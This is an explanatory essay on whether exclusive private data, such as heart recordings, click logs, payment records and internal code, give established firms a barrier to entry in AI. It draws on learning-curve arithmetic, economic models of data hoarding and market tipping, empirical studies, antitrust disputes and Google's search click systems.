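# Private and non-textual data as a barrier to entry in AI

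## Which data the public web does not contain, and why it matters to a model

Developers train an artificial intelligence (AI) model by running a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a large body of examples. Most of the examples used to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have come from the public web. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, supplied around 80% of the tokens (the word fragments in which developers count text) that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, according to *No, AI hasn’t run out of data*, an essay from OpenMined, a non-profit that works on access to private data. Anyone with enough storage can download the same archive, so start-ups and large companies have roughly equal access to this one input.

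AI developers do not have equal access to a hospital's heart recordings, the clicks on a search page, a bank's payment log or a software company's internal code. These are private data, meaning data that the holder can keep others from using, whether or not they are personal or secret. A mapping company's street photographs, for example, may be private in this sense even if they show nothing confidential. Where a good model needs such data, their ownership may be a barrier to entry, an obstacle that newcomers to a market face and established firms do not.

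An outsider is anyone who wants to build a competing model but lacks access to the holder's data. Outsiders include new firms and, often, academic groups, firms in other countries and developers of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone may download). A company can be a holder in one market and an outsider in another. OpenAI, for example, has its users' conversations with ChatGPT but can get hospital records only if a hospital agrees to supply them.

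Some outsiders can buy much more data than others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all state that they license training data from third parties, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a review of six developers' privacy policies. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) reports that Google pays the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year and that OpenAI's agreement with the publisher News Corp is worth more than $250 million over five years. Few university groups could pay either sum. They may be losing free data too, because the measures websites take against AI companies' crawlers also block researchers and web archives, according to *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025).

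### Four kinds of data

Sensor data are recordings of the physical world by cameras, radar, lidar (ranging by laser), robot joints or instruments. One record might be an electrocardiogram, stored as a table of voltages. The table has a row for each instant and a column for each of twelve leads, the channels through which the machine picks up the heart's electrical activity. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) trained models on 2.3 million such recordings from 1.6 million patients.

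Behavioural data are logs of what people do with a product, such as queries, clicks, edits and purchases. If somebody searches for "boiler losing pressure", skips two results, opens the third and stays there for four minutes, the log of that visit is one record. Logging software collects these records without the user filling in a form, so *Why collect data?*, a chapter on gathering data for public AI projects, likens it to a sensor. Chatbots produce large amounts of behavioural data. OpenMined notes that by mid-2025 ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion prompts a day.

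Operational data are the records an organisation makes in the course of its work. For example, a bank records the amount, shop, time and country of a card payment. If the cardholder disputes the charge as fraud, the bank adds the dispute to the record some weeks later. Much of the record's value for a fraud model comes from this later entry, because it shows how the case turned out.

Enterprise data are a company's internal documents, code, databases and records of how work is done. A single record could contain a bug report, the code change an engineer wrote in response, a reviewer's objection and the corrected version. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024), which gives rough estimates of all the world's text, puts private code at 20 trillion tokens and public code at 0.78 trillion, though some of the private code has probably been permanently lost.

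The boundaries between these kinds of data are loose. The same medical appointment can produce an electrocardiogram, which is sensor data, and a diagnosis code on the bill, which is operational data. The kind of data also doesn't determine whether it is private. The 2.3 million heart recordings are sensor data, but they form one of the largest public collections of their type.

### What a model cannot infer

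A developer without access to private records is at a disadvantage only if its model cannot infer their contents from other sources. The test is whether a model trained on everything on the public web could predict those contents closely enough to do the task as well as a model trained on the records themselves. If it could, the data are inferable from the web, and owning them gives no protection from competitors.

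Some data that look valuable can be inferred, or at least replaced. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, without the archive of expert games that would once have seemed a strong asset for a company building a Go program. The rules of Go are public and determine who has won, so a computer can generate any number of correctly scored games. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, give this example among others and conclude that training on machine-made data has shown most promise where outputs are easy to verify, as in mathematics, programming and games.

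Data can be missing from the public web for three reasons. The first is that nobody published them. A model can learn from the web how suppliers and customers usually write to each other, but not what discount a particular supplier agreed to last March, because the only record is an email on a company server.

Sometimes the web contains a description of an action but not the measured signal or the outcome. Cardiology textbooks describe in words how an irregular heartbeat looks on a trace, but a model that reads traces has to learn from voltages paired with diagnoses. In *Escaping Plato's Cave*, sunildaluvoy gives an example from telephone networks. A model can learn from text that many people commute at 8 a.m., but the network's logs record the actual journeys, as phones pass from mast to mast, and the resulting rate of dropped calls.

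What people have put on the web also covers mostly common cases, not rare ones. There is plenty of public video of cars turning left, but little of a mattress sliding off a lorry at dusk, in rain, filmed from the car behind. Synthetic data (data that a computer program generates) are a poor remedy unless the program already represents the rare case. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas conclude that such data cannot fully replace diverse real data for unusual cases and new domains. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, makes the stronger claim that synthetic data do not expand coverage beyond existing domains at all. AlphaZero is a counterexample to the stronger claim, but it relied on a complete set of rules, which nobody has for traffic or disease.

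willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, observes that where AI systems currently underperform, the domain is almost always one with thin web coverage and private or expensive data. That fits the argument without proving it, since the same domains may be hard for other reasons, such as slow feedback or disagreement among experts about the right answer.

### The learning curve

Suppose the data do fail the test, and the outsider has some of them but fewer than the holder. The learning curve, the relation between the amount of training data and a model's error, gives a first estimate of the cost:

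L(D) = E + B / D^b

D is the number of training examples. L(D) is the error that a model trained on those examples makes on examples it has not seen. For language models, this error is usually the "loss", which is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. E is the irreducible error, which remains however much data of the same kind the developer adds. B / D^b is the reducible error, which more data can remove. The positive constant B sets its scale, and the exponent b determines how fast it shrinks as D grows.

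Li and colleagues fitted this formula to electrocardiogram models, and versions of it are standard for language models. It does not hold everywhere. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) distinguishes a plateau at very small D, where the model does no better than a best guess, then a long stretch where the reducible error follows the power law, and finally a floor at E. Text has this floor because many different words could reasonably come next. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) identifies it with the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of natural text, which would remain even with an infinite model and infinite data.

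B cancels out in a comparison between two developers who use the same method. Multiplying the data by k multiplies the reducible error by k^(−b). If b is 0.3, an outsider with a tenth of the holder's data has 10^0.3 times the holder's reducible error, which is almost exactly double.

How much the outsider's doubled reducible error matters depends on E. If E = 1 and the holder's reducible error is 0.10, the holder's total error is 1.10 and the outsider's is 1.20, about 9% higher. If E = 0, the totals are 0.10 and 0.20, so the outsider's error is twice the holder's. The table shows the same calculation for a flatter and a steeper curve, keeping the holder's reducible error at 0.10 and the outsider's data at a tenth of the holder's.

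| Exponent b | Outsider's reducible error | Outsider's total error if E = 1 | Gap to the holder's 1.10 | Data needed to halve reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.126 | 1.126 | 2% | 1,024 times as much |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 9% | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 1.32 | 20% | 4 times as much |

If the curve is flat, an outsider loses little by having less data, and the holder gains little by collecting more. A steep curve increases both the outsider's loss and the value of each new batch of data to whoever can get it. That added value matters if there is a data feedback loop, in which more users bring more data, which improves the product and brings in more users.

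The example assumes that both developers have the same kind of data and so face the same E, but developers often have different kinds. A bank that sees a customer's salary payments as well as the loan application can predict default better than a lender that sees only the application. A million more applications would not close the part of the gap that comes from the missing salary data, so the lender has a higher E in the formula. An outsider that lacks a whole variable is therefore at a greater disadvantage than one that only has fewer rows, and no value of b captures it.

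Estimates of b may be unreliable. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that, for six Pythia language models of different sizes, leaving the irreducible term out of the fit changed the exponent by a factor of nearly two. That exponent was for model size, but the same omission can distort the exponent for data. If the true value of b were 0.15 instead of 0.3, an outsider with a tenth of the data would have about 1.4 times the holder's reducible error, rather than twice.

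The exponent also depends on the training method. Li and colleagues compared models that learned from doctors' labels with models that first learned from the structure of unlabelled heart recordings. On datasets other than the one used for training, the second method had up to 16 times the data-scaling efficiency, which the exponent measures. They also cite earlier benchmarks where larger training sets did not consistently improve results, and they attribute this inconsistency to studies that varied architecture and training method at once. So an outsider with a better method may beat a holder with more data, at least until the holder adopts it too.

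### Rare events

An average error can hide the fact that the data contains no examples of some event. If an event has probability q of appearing in one draw, the chance of seeing it at least once in D independent draws is 1 − (1 − q)^D, which is close to 1 − e^(−Dq) for small q. Zhao and Ren use this expression for features a model has not yet encountered.

Suppose a driving event occurs on average once in 10 million miles, and each mile is an independent draw. A company with 200 million miles of recordings, which is within reach of a large commercial fleet, would expect 20 examples. An outsider with 1 million miles would expect 0.1 examples and have a 90% chance, e^(−0.1), of having none. It would need about 30 million miles for a 95% chance of at least one. One example may well be too few, and real miles are not independent. A test car that circles the same district every day collects less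 new information per mile than this calculation assumes.

This outsider has one two-hundredth of the holder's data and probably no examples of the event in question. With b = 0.3, the learning curve puts its reducible error at about five times the holder's, which looks bad but tolerable. That average barely reflects the missing examples, because the event almost never appears in an ordinary test set either. Average error is therefore the wrong measure when the event is as serious as a child running out from behind a bus.

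The two calculations are connected. Zhao and Ren derive the power law from the rarity of features. They rank the features of a task from common to rare, with the frequency of the feature at rank r falling as r^(−z) and its contribution to the error as r^(−w), where z and w are both above 1. They assume that a model learns a feature the first time it appears. The reducible error is then the sum of the contributions of all unseen features, and for large D it falls with exponent b = (w − 1)/z. With w = 1.6 and z = 2, b is 0.3. The smooth curve is thus a sum over many separate features, each either seen or unseen. A feature usually goes unseen while its expected count is below one, so with z = 2 an outsider's model trained on a tenth of the data will have seen roughly a third as many features as the holder's, and the missing two-thirds will be the rarer ones.

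An outsider without this data can sometimes stage or simulate the event instead, if it knows that the event happens and what it looks like. The holder has learned from 200 million miles, among other things, which events are worth staging.

### How much private data exists

*Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), an essay by Andrew Trask and Lacey Strahm for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, gives the largest figure in circulation for the world's digitised data. They estimate that people, companies and governments have digitised some 180 zettabytes, and they treat most of it as private and unused. The largest training set they list, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, is about 180 terabytes, or a billionth of that amount. They conclude that AI developers are limited by access to data rather than by its scarcity.

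The figure of 180 zettabytes matches a forecast by the market research firm IDC, which counts all the data the world creates, captures, replicates and consumes in a year (IDC, 2025). IDC's 2021 release *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate* put the total for 2020 at 64.2 zettabytes and forecast growth of 23% a year, which gives 181 zettabytes for 2025. This is a yearly flow that includes copies, and most of it is not kept. Less than 2% of the new data of 2020 survived into 2021. The world's storage capacity was 6.7 zettabytes in 2020 and would have reached about 16 by 2025 at the growth rate IDC forecast for storage. The figure therefore overstates the stock of private data by a factor of ten or more, though even a hundredth of it would be far larger than any training set.

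The more serious objection is that some bytes are more useful than others. In a Hacker News discussion of the essay, the commenter jerf argued that 70 petabytes of temperature readings would have negative value to a commercial language model, because the model would use capacity on predicting temperatures. Much of the world's data is roughly like this. IDC forecast that connected devices alone would produce 79.4 zettabytes in 2025, most of it video from sources such as surveillance cameras. Trask replied that he agreed in spirit but found it hard to believe that 200 terabytes could fully describe the world. He named health as the clearest case of data that language models lack.

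The ratio of private to public data is much smaller when only text is counted. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens in 2024, and that closed content platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion. Educating Silicon estimates that stored instant messages hold 650 trillion tokens and stored email 1,200 trillion. By these figures, there is perhaps four to thirty times as much private text as public text, depending on how much of the web one counts as usable. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that adding the platforms and messages would delay a shortage of training text by only about a year and a half. They doubt that developers could use even that much, because doing so would breach privacy, much social media writing is low quality, and the data is divided among rival owners.

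For a general language model, private data adds modestly to what the web already supplies. The 2.3 million heart recordings would add almost nothing to such a model's English, but they are most of the available training data for a model that reads heart traces.

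## When exclusive data protects a firm: models and measurements

Data are nonrival, meaning that many firms can use them at once without using them up. A delivery van is rival because only one firm can drive it at a time, but a hundred developers could train on the same million heart recordings without degrading them. Data are also excludable, because the holder can keep others out by encrypting the files or restricting who can log in.

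Data are nonrival, so a firm that shares them can still use them. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2020) argue that firms may hoard their data anyway, because a buyer could use them to displace the seller. An earlier version, their 2019 working paper, contrasts data with ideas, which are also nonrival but tend to leak, for example when engineers change jobs. Each company developing driverless cars keeps its recordings to itself, even though anyone can learn how machine learning works.

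### Why holders hoard

In the working paper's model, every sale produces one piece of data. A firm's output is D^η × L, where D is the data it can use, L is its labour and η measures how much data matter. The firm uses all its own data and chooses what fraction to sell. Selling data brings in money but makes a competitor more likely to take over the firm's product. In the numerical example, a firm that sold all its data would face a displacement rate of 20% a year, so it could expect to last five years.

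Jones and Tonetti compare four arrangements. Welfare here counts both what people consume and what they lose in privacy.

| Who controls the sale of data | Share of data that other firms get | Welfare relative to the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| A planner who weighs output against privacy | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms | 13% | 92.5% |
| Nobody, because the law bans sales | 0% | 39.6% |

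The 13% depends heavily on the assumed risk of displacement. In the model, the share of data that firms sell is inversely proportional to the square root of that risk, so cutting the risk to a quarter would double the share to about 26%. Jones and Tonetti say this risk is among the parameters they are least sure of, and they offer the numbers as an illustration rather than a measurement. They also assume that data help a rival displace the seller, so the model can explain why a firm that fears displacement would hoard data, but it can't be used to test whether that fear is well founded.

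Some holders of exclusive data share it with competitors. *Why Specialist Firms Willingly Give Their Data to Big-Tech Rivals*, a summary of research by Hemant Bhargava and three co-authors, describes conditions in which a specialist firm gains by giving its data, even for free, to a large technology company that has entered its market. The research paper, *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets*, predicts that general-purpose AI companies will offer products in fields such as healthcare partly to collect data. A company that is given the data presumably has less reason to compete for the specialist's customers.

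### The data feedback loop

Having a lot of data may also help a firm collect more. For example, a navigation app collects speed data from drivers' phones and records that a trip forecast at 20 minutes took 31. The developer retrains the model on such errors, and its forecasts improve. Some drivers notice and switch from a rival app. Their phones then send data from roads and hours that the app had covered poorly, which improves the forecasts again.

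The loop stops if any step fails. Drivers may not notice that a forecast has become 30 seconds more accurate, or the new users may drive the same roads as the old ones and add no new information.

Suppose that 1% more data makes the product s% better, and that a 1% better product attracts t% more users, each of whom supplies the usual amount of data. An initial data advantage of 1% then adds another st% on the first pass through the loop, (st)²% on the second, and so on. If st is below 1, the total advantage is 1/(1 − st) per cent. With s = 0.1 and t = 2, the total is 1.25%, so the loop enlarges the original advantage by a quarter. If st stays at 1 or more, the advantage keeps growing until the leader has no more customers to win.

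Jones and Tonetti's model contains a weak feedback loop in which more output yields more data and more data yield more output. They set η at 0.06, which makes output proportional to labour raised to the power 1/(1 − 0.06). Doubling a firm's workforce multiplies its output by 2.09 instead of 2.

### A market that tips

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a much more drastic result. They model two firms that compete on quality and take turns to invest in it. If firm 1's quality exceeds firm 2's by Δ, a number between −1 and 1, firm 1 gets a share (1 + Δ)/2 of the customers. Raising quality by an amount x costs a firm

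c = γx²/2 + αx(1 − share)

where "share" is the fraction of customers the firm had in the previous period. The parameter γ sets how hard innovation is for everybody, and α sets how much user data help. The last term works as a surcharge on firms with few users.

If γ = 1 and α = 0.4, a firm with 80% of the customers pays 0.125 plus a surcharge of 0.04, or 0.165, to raise quality by 0.5. Its rival, with the other 20%, pays 0.125 plus 0.16, or 0.285, which is 73% more for the same improvement. The larger firm can afford to improve more, so it gains customers and pays an even smaller surcharge next time.

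A market tips when one firm ends up with all the demand. Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that, over a long enough horizon, the market tips from almost any starting position. The range of starting positions from which both firms keep some customers throughout shrinks exponentially. With the same values of γ and α, it shrinks by a factor of at least 1.2 every two periods, so at most 6.5% of the range is left after 30 periods.

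Innovation then nearly stops. The losing firm gives up because it knows that the winner can match any improvement more cheaply, and the winner no longer needs to spend on innovation. The winner continues to collect data, but mainly as a deterrent. If quality decays over time, for instance because users' interests change, the market still tips and the winner invests only a little.

An entrant with better technology may fail in such a market. Unless its costs are much lower than the incumbent's, it needs more than half the customers immediately after launch, because the incumbent moves next and can draw on its stock of data. If data from one market also make innovation cheaper in another, a firm that dominates the first can enter the second and come to dominate it too, which Prüfer and Schottmüller call a domino effect.

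If both firms must share all their user data, each pays what it would pay with every customer in the market, γx²/2, and the surcharge disappears. A small firm can then stay in business indefinitely, at least when innovation is not too cheap and the firms do not value the future too highly. The effect on total welfare is ambiguous because two firms now pay for similar research. Prüfer and Schottmüller's simulations suggest that the benefits outweigh this cost when α is high.

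Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that the result depends on the assumption that quality has no upper limit. If there were a limit, the leader would have little left to gain as it got close, and the smaller firm would catch up as long as some customers kept buying from it.

### A lead that fades

The learning curve has a limit of this sort, the irreducible error. In the earlier example, where b is 0.3, an outsider with a tenth of the holder's data had a reducible error of 0.20 and the holder had 0.10. If both firms collect ten times as much data, their reducible errors fall to about 0.10 and 0.05. The holder still has ten times the data and half the reducible error, but the gap a customer might notice has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.05. Another tenfold increase in data shrinks it to 0.025.

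Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, model two firms that improve their products by learning from customers over time. The leader's advantage depends on the shape of each firm's learning curve (how its product improves with data), how far along the curve each firm is, and what customers believe. An entrant soon has a product about as good as the leader's if the curve flattens early, but if the curve is still steep at the leader's position, every new customer helps the leader improve its product.

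The advantage also depends on whether a customer's data improve the product for all customers or only for that one. Hagiu (2024) distinguishes these two feedback loops in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*. In across-user learning, a firm pools its customers' data to improve the product, which attracts more customers. In within-user learning, the product improves for a customer as they use it, which leads them to use it more. A dictation program does the first when it learns a regional accent from thousands of speakers, and the second when it learns how one surgeon pronounces drug names.

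Within-user learning makes existing customers reluctant to leave, because a surgeon who switches to a rival program has to train it from nothing. It gives a surgeon who has never used either program no such reason to prefer the incumbent. Across-user learning does attract new customers, since the incumbent's program already recognizes their accent. It also makes customers' beliefs matter, because a buyer who plans to stay for years will care which program other people are going to choose. Prüfer and Schottmüller leave beliefs out, as customers in their model pick whichever product is best at the time.

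In *Is knowledge power?*, a summary for non-specialists, Hagiu and Wright write that learning from data does not guarantee a lasting barrier to entry. In its companion piece, *Data-enabled learning*, they add that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones, such as those of a telephone network, where each subscriber directly values the others' presence.

Maryam Farboodi and Laura Veldkamp give a further reason to expect a limit. In their 2019 growth model of the data economy, as Jones and Tonetti describe it, data are information that reduces forecast errors, so their value has a ceiling. If a shop loses £1,000 a week by stocking the wrong goods, even perfect forecasts could save it no more than £1,000 a week. Jones and Tonetti think their own main results would still hold with such a ceiling. They also note that firms keep finding new applications for data, each with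 its own ceiling. A leader that has reached the ceiling in one application may therefore still gain from data in the next, though it has to beat its rivals there too.

### What the measurements found

*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2018), by Patrick Bajari and co-authors, used Amazon's internal records to study the company's weekly sales forecasts. It separated the effect of a longer sales history for a product from the effect of more products in the same category. According to Jones and Tonetti, forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks on record. Adding products to a category did little to improve the forecasts in it.

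A square-root law corresponds to b = 0.5 in the learning curve, which is steep. If the errors follow this law exactly, a seller with one year of history makes errors 2.2 times as large as a seller with five years. Four years later, the newcomer has five years of history and the incumbent nine, and the ratio falls to 1.3, so the incumbent's head start is real but shrinks with time. The breadth of Amazon's data, which is what people usually have in mind when they speak of that data, hardly improved the forecasts. The evidence comes from one company and one task, and it concerns forecast accuracy, not profits or the survival of competitors.

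In image recognition, error falls more slowly as data grows. Jones and Tonetti calculated five exponents from published results by Google, with training sets of 10 million to 300 million images, and by Facebook. The exponents ranged from 0.033 to 0.143, with a mean of 0.082. At the mean, doubling the data cuts the error by about 6%, and a developer with a tenth of the images makes about 21% more errors. The Google results showed no sign of levelling off, so the holder of more data kept a small advantage throughout that range. The calculation does not separate out irreducible error, and subtracting it would make the exponent for the remaining error larger. Jones and Tonetti also cite a 2017 study by Joel Hestness and colleagues that found exponents from 0.07 to 0.35 across speech, translation and images. With those exponents, an outsider with a tenth of the data would have between 1.2 and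 2.2 times the holder's error.

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, uses a measure closer to commercial success than accuracy is: how much commercial software a company develops. It follows Chinese facial-recognition companies that won police contracts. These contracts bring money and reputation as well as video, so comparing companies with and without them would reveal little about the effect of data. The study instead compares contracts from agencies with many surveillance cameras to contracts from agencies with few, before and after each award. Companies with the data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software. This is good evidence that private data can help a firm beyond the job that produced them. It is weaker evidence of a barrier to entry, because the study measures what the recipients gained,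 not whether other companies failed for lack of the video.

James Bessen and co-authors surveyed AI start-ups for *The Role of Data for AI Startup Growth* (2022) and found that those with proprietary training data were more likely to have raised venture capital. Investors evidently value such data or something associated with it. A capable team may be better at both collecting data and raising money, and a survey can't easily separate that effect from the effect of the data itself. Investors who believe that data will keep competitors out may also be wrong. The finding does show that some newcomers have proprietary data of their own.

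### The dispute over AI markets

Competition authorities have had to take positions before much of this evidence was conclusive. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has warned that a shortage of public data would favour large technology companies, which can train on data from the users of their other services. In merger guidelines issued in 2023, the FTC and the Justice Department said that a platform may weaken its rivals by buying data and then denying them access to it. Both positions appear in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a critique by Abbott and Marar of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute.

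In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) makes a fuller case for entrenchment. She directs a centre at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly. She argues that large companies gain power by combining their own users' data with licensed, scraped and synthetic data, setting the terms on which others may have access, and collecting new data from every product in which they install a model. In her view, comparing how much data each company has misses these sources of power. Google has more than 500 million users on each of 15 services, and users upload over 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Google trains on YouTube videos but has told other companies that doing so would breach YouTube's terms of service.

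These facts show that outsiders lack something Google has, but not how much worse their models are as a result, which determines whether the exclusion matters. Radsch gives no learning curve or comparison that would measure this. One of her examples is partly evidence against exclusion, because Reddit sold its users' posts to OpenAI as well as to Google. Such sales are expected when a good is nonrival and its owner doesn't compete with the buyers, though few outsiders could afford the price.

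Abbott and Marar reply that developers can license data, buy them from brokers, scrape them or generate them, and that investors will fund this. By March 2024, Anthropic had raised $5 billion and the French company Mistral $553 million. They regard data as a capital cost like any other. They count an entry cost as a barrier only if it leaves consumers worse off than the proposed remedy would. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "barrier" means, since a dataset that costs a billion dollars to reproduce could keep out every university in the world without meeting their definition.

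An open market also includes only the data that holders choose to sell. In Jones and Tonetti's example, holders sell 13% of their data, and a survey of data brokers would miss the other 87%.

The history of chatbots is stronger evidence for Abbott and Marar. Google had decades of user data when OpenAI released ChatGPT, yet in December 2025 ChatGPT had 61.3% of the chatbot market and Google's Gemini had 14.6%, according to figures Abbott and Marar cite. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) found that 16 laboratories had overtaken the original GPT-4 by November 2024, little more than a year after their first draft described a market with a single clear leader. One of the fastest was Elon Musk's xAI, which reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. xAI had close ties to the social network X as well as money to spend, so its rise doesn't show that a firm can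 do without private data.

Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, reports that on some benchmarks the gap between the best closed and open-weight models narrowed from 8.04% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. He argues that the gap would have persisted or widened if private data had been decisive.

All this evidence comes from general language models trained mostly on the public web. It shows that user data were not decisive in a market where everyone could get the main training data. We can infer very little from it about a model that reads heart traces or predicts card fraud. Abbott points out that data which matter in one application may be useless in another. He also notes that in factories, the records an AI maintenance tool needs come from the customer's own machines and manuals. If the customer can give those records to any supplier, the established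 supplier has no exclusive data.

*Artificial Intelligence markets*, a brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and estimates that quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period. Eight developers offered the best available performance at some price, compared with two developers three years earlier, and most held such a position for only a few months. But the brief also lists data among the concentrated inputs and warns of exclusive partnerships and feedback loops. It measures the signs of competition, but describes the risks from data only as features of the market that might cause harm later.

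That difference is awkward for regulators, because in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model a market may look competitive for many periods before it tips. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj predict concentration on similar grounds. They list six assets that could entrench the leaders, including non-public training data, data feedback and computing power, so if the market does become concentrated, it will be hard to tell how much of that is due to data.

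The two camps also disagree about remedies. Prüfer and Schottmüller favour compulsory sharing where data matter a great deal. Hagiu and Wright warn that it may hurt customers. Abbott warns that firms would spend less on collecting and cleaning data if they had to hand over the results. Prüfer and Schottmüller's model cannot account for Abbott's objection, because it assumes that user data are a free by-product of sales. The objection is stronger for labelled medical images, which somebody has to pay experts to produce, than for click logs.

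### Whether synthetic data help outsiders

Legal scholars Michal Gal and Orla Lynskey argued in a 2024 article, *Synthetic Data*, that synthetic data will weaken incumbents. Synthetic data can replace collected data altogether or enlarge a collection that would otherwise be too small to use. Either way, a newcomer needs less collected data, so being first is less of an advantage and companies have less reason to merge to obtain data. Gal and Lynskey concluded that rules such as mandatory data sharing might become obsolete in some markets.

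Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, answer that this depends on how much the data's maker already knows about the world. They divide synthetic data into three types, one of which, simulated data, comes almost entirely from background knowledge such as the rules of a game or the laws of physics. Where that knowledge is public and reliable, an outsider can simulate data as well as anyone, and Gal and Lynskey's argument holds.

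Data augmentation extends a collected sample by relying on assumptions. Three data points might lie on a line, a parabola or a triangle, and a program that fills in the space between them has to use one of these shapes. A larger sample requires fewer assumptions, and the incumbent can run the same program on its own, larger sample, which probably contains more unusual cases. Augmentation can't multiply examples of a rare event that the sample lacks, and it can't supply a missing variable unless the outsider already knows how that variable relates to the rest.

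Transformed data are real records altered to protect privacy or trade secrets. They can help an outsider only if the holder releases them, and they are usually less accurate than the originals.

Cofone and colleagues allow for an exception. If the learning curve flattens, a small sample plus synthetic data may bring an outsider to the flat part, where the incumbent's extra records add little. They expect this to be rare but regard it as an empirical question. They argue correctly that incumbents can use synthetic data too, but the outsider could still benefit more. On a flattening curve, an equal proportional increase in everyone's data narrows the absolute gap in performance, as in the calculation above. This requires synthetic data to be nearly as informative as real data, which they often aren't for rare cases.

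### Conditions for a barrier

Exclusive data keep an outsider out of a market when four conditions hold together. A fifth determines how long the barrier lasts.

1. The outsider has no adequate substitute. It cannot infer the data from the web, buy something similar, collect its own at a bearable cost or simulate them from public knowledge.
2. More data would still reduce the outsider's error appreciably, or the holder records a variable or a rare event that the outsider's data lack. The relevant slope is the one at the outsider's amount of data, which may be steep even where the holder's curve has gone flat.
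3. Customers or regulators care about the difference in error. A small gap may decide who can sell a driverless car and go unnoticed in a program that suggests films.
4. The holder is able and willing to exclude. Its customers cannot take their records elsewhere, no law compels it to share, it earns more by keeping the data than by selling them, and outsiders cannot recover what the data taught its model through distillation, that is, by training on the model's outputs.
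5. The holder's lead renews itself. This happens if old data lose their value quickly and only a firm with many users can replace them, or if a feedback loop keeps adding data that are new in kind. Otherwise the outsider catches up as its own records accumulate, as a new seller would with Amazon's forecasts.

In the same market, the first condition can hold for a university group but not for a company that can afford to send out its own fleet of cars or pay a thousand hospitals for their records.

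## Web search: what queries and clicks teach a ranking system

A search engine finds pages that match a query and then puts them in order. It finds them in an index, a database of web pages that a program called a crawler has copied. A competitor with enough money can crawl the same public pages. To order the pages, search engines also use behavioural data: what earlier users typed, which results they clicked and how soon they came back.

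A crawler cannot collect records of queries and clicks because no web page contains them. A page's text shows what it is about, and links from other sites give some idea of its reputation, but neither shows whether a person who typed a particular query found what they wanted there. The search engine that answered the query records it and what the user did next, and its owner has little reason to publish either.

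### A rare query and the log it leaves

Suppose somebody types "wasps in blue tit box april". The search engine finds pages that contain most of these words and puts a pest-control company first, a nest-box shop second and a birdwatchers' forum fourth. The user opens the company's page, finds a price list for clearing lofts, and returns to the results page six seconds later. Then they open the forum thread, where several people have had the same problem, and do not return.

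The log now contains a quick return from the company's page and a long visit to the forum thread, both stored under this query. One user's behaviour proves little, since the user may have left the thread open without reading it. But if most later users also return quickly from the company's page and stay on the thread, the engine can move the thread to first place for this query, although neither page has changed. *Google’s Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*, a statement of the case against the company, quotes testimony on this process from Parakhin, a Microsoft witness in the US antitrust case against Google. Parakhin said that once people have read some results and clicked straight back from others, a search engine can memorise which ones are good.

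But a raw count of clicks would be misleading. *An engine not a camera* (2024) describes an experiment that rearranged Google's results and found that clicks depended on a result's position as well as its content. So the pest-control company gets some of its clicks just because it is listed first, and the forum thread would get more if it were listed higher than fourth. The search engine has to correct for this, for instance by comparing each result's clicks with the usual number for its position.

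The ranking system also needs enough visits. If the forum thread satisfies 60% of the people who open it and the company's page satisfies 40%, it takes roughly 50 visits to each page to tell the difference from chance. A popular query may bring in that many within minutes, but a rare one can take years. Rare queries, which search companies call the long tail, together make up much of the traffic. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) found that over 12 months, 38.7% of searches on Microsoft's Bing were for queries that Bing received fewer than 100 times.

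### Navboost, Glue and RankEmbed

Much of what outsiders know about Google's logs comes from the antitrust case. In August 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in general search through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. A year later, in its decision on remedies, the court described three systems that use click data (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

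Glue is a very large query log. For each search, it records the text and language of the query, the user's location and type of device, and everything that appeared on the results page, including maps and images. It also records clicks, hovers and the time the user spent on the page, along with Google's spelling corrections and other interpretations of the query.

Navboost is the part of Glue that handles ordinary web results. It adds up 13 months of clicks for each query and result, and a Google witness compared it to a giant table. In the example, the row for the wasp query would show many quick returns from the company's page and few from the forum thread. Such a table is most useful for queries that people repeat, because it has no row for a query that nobody has typed before.

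RankEmbed, which Google later developed into RankEmbedBERT, can handle new queries. It is a neural network that converts queries and pages into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a query ends up close to the pages that suit it, even if they use different words. What the network learned from "wasps in blue tit box" can then help with "insects nesting in bird house spring". Google trains the network on a sample from 70 days of search logs and on scores that human raters gave to search results.

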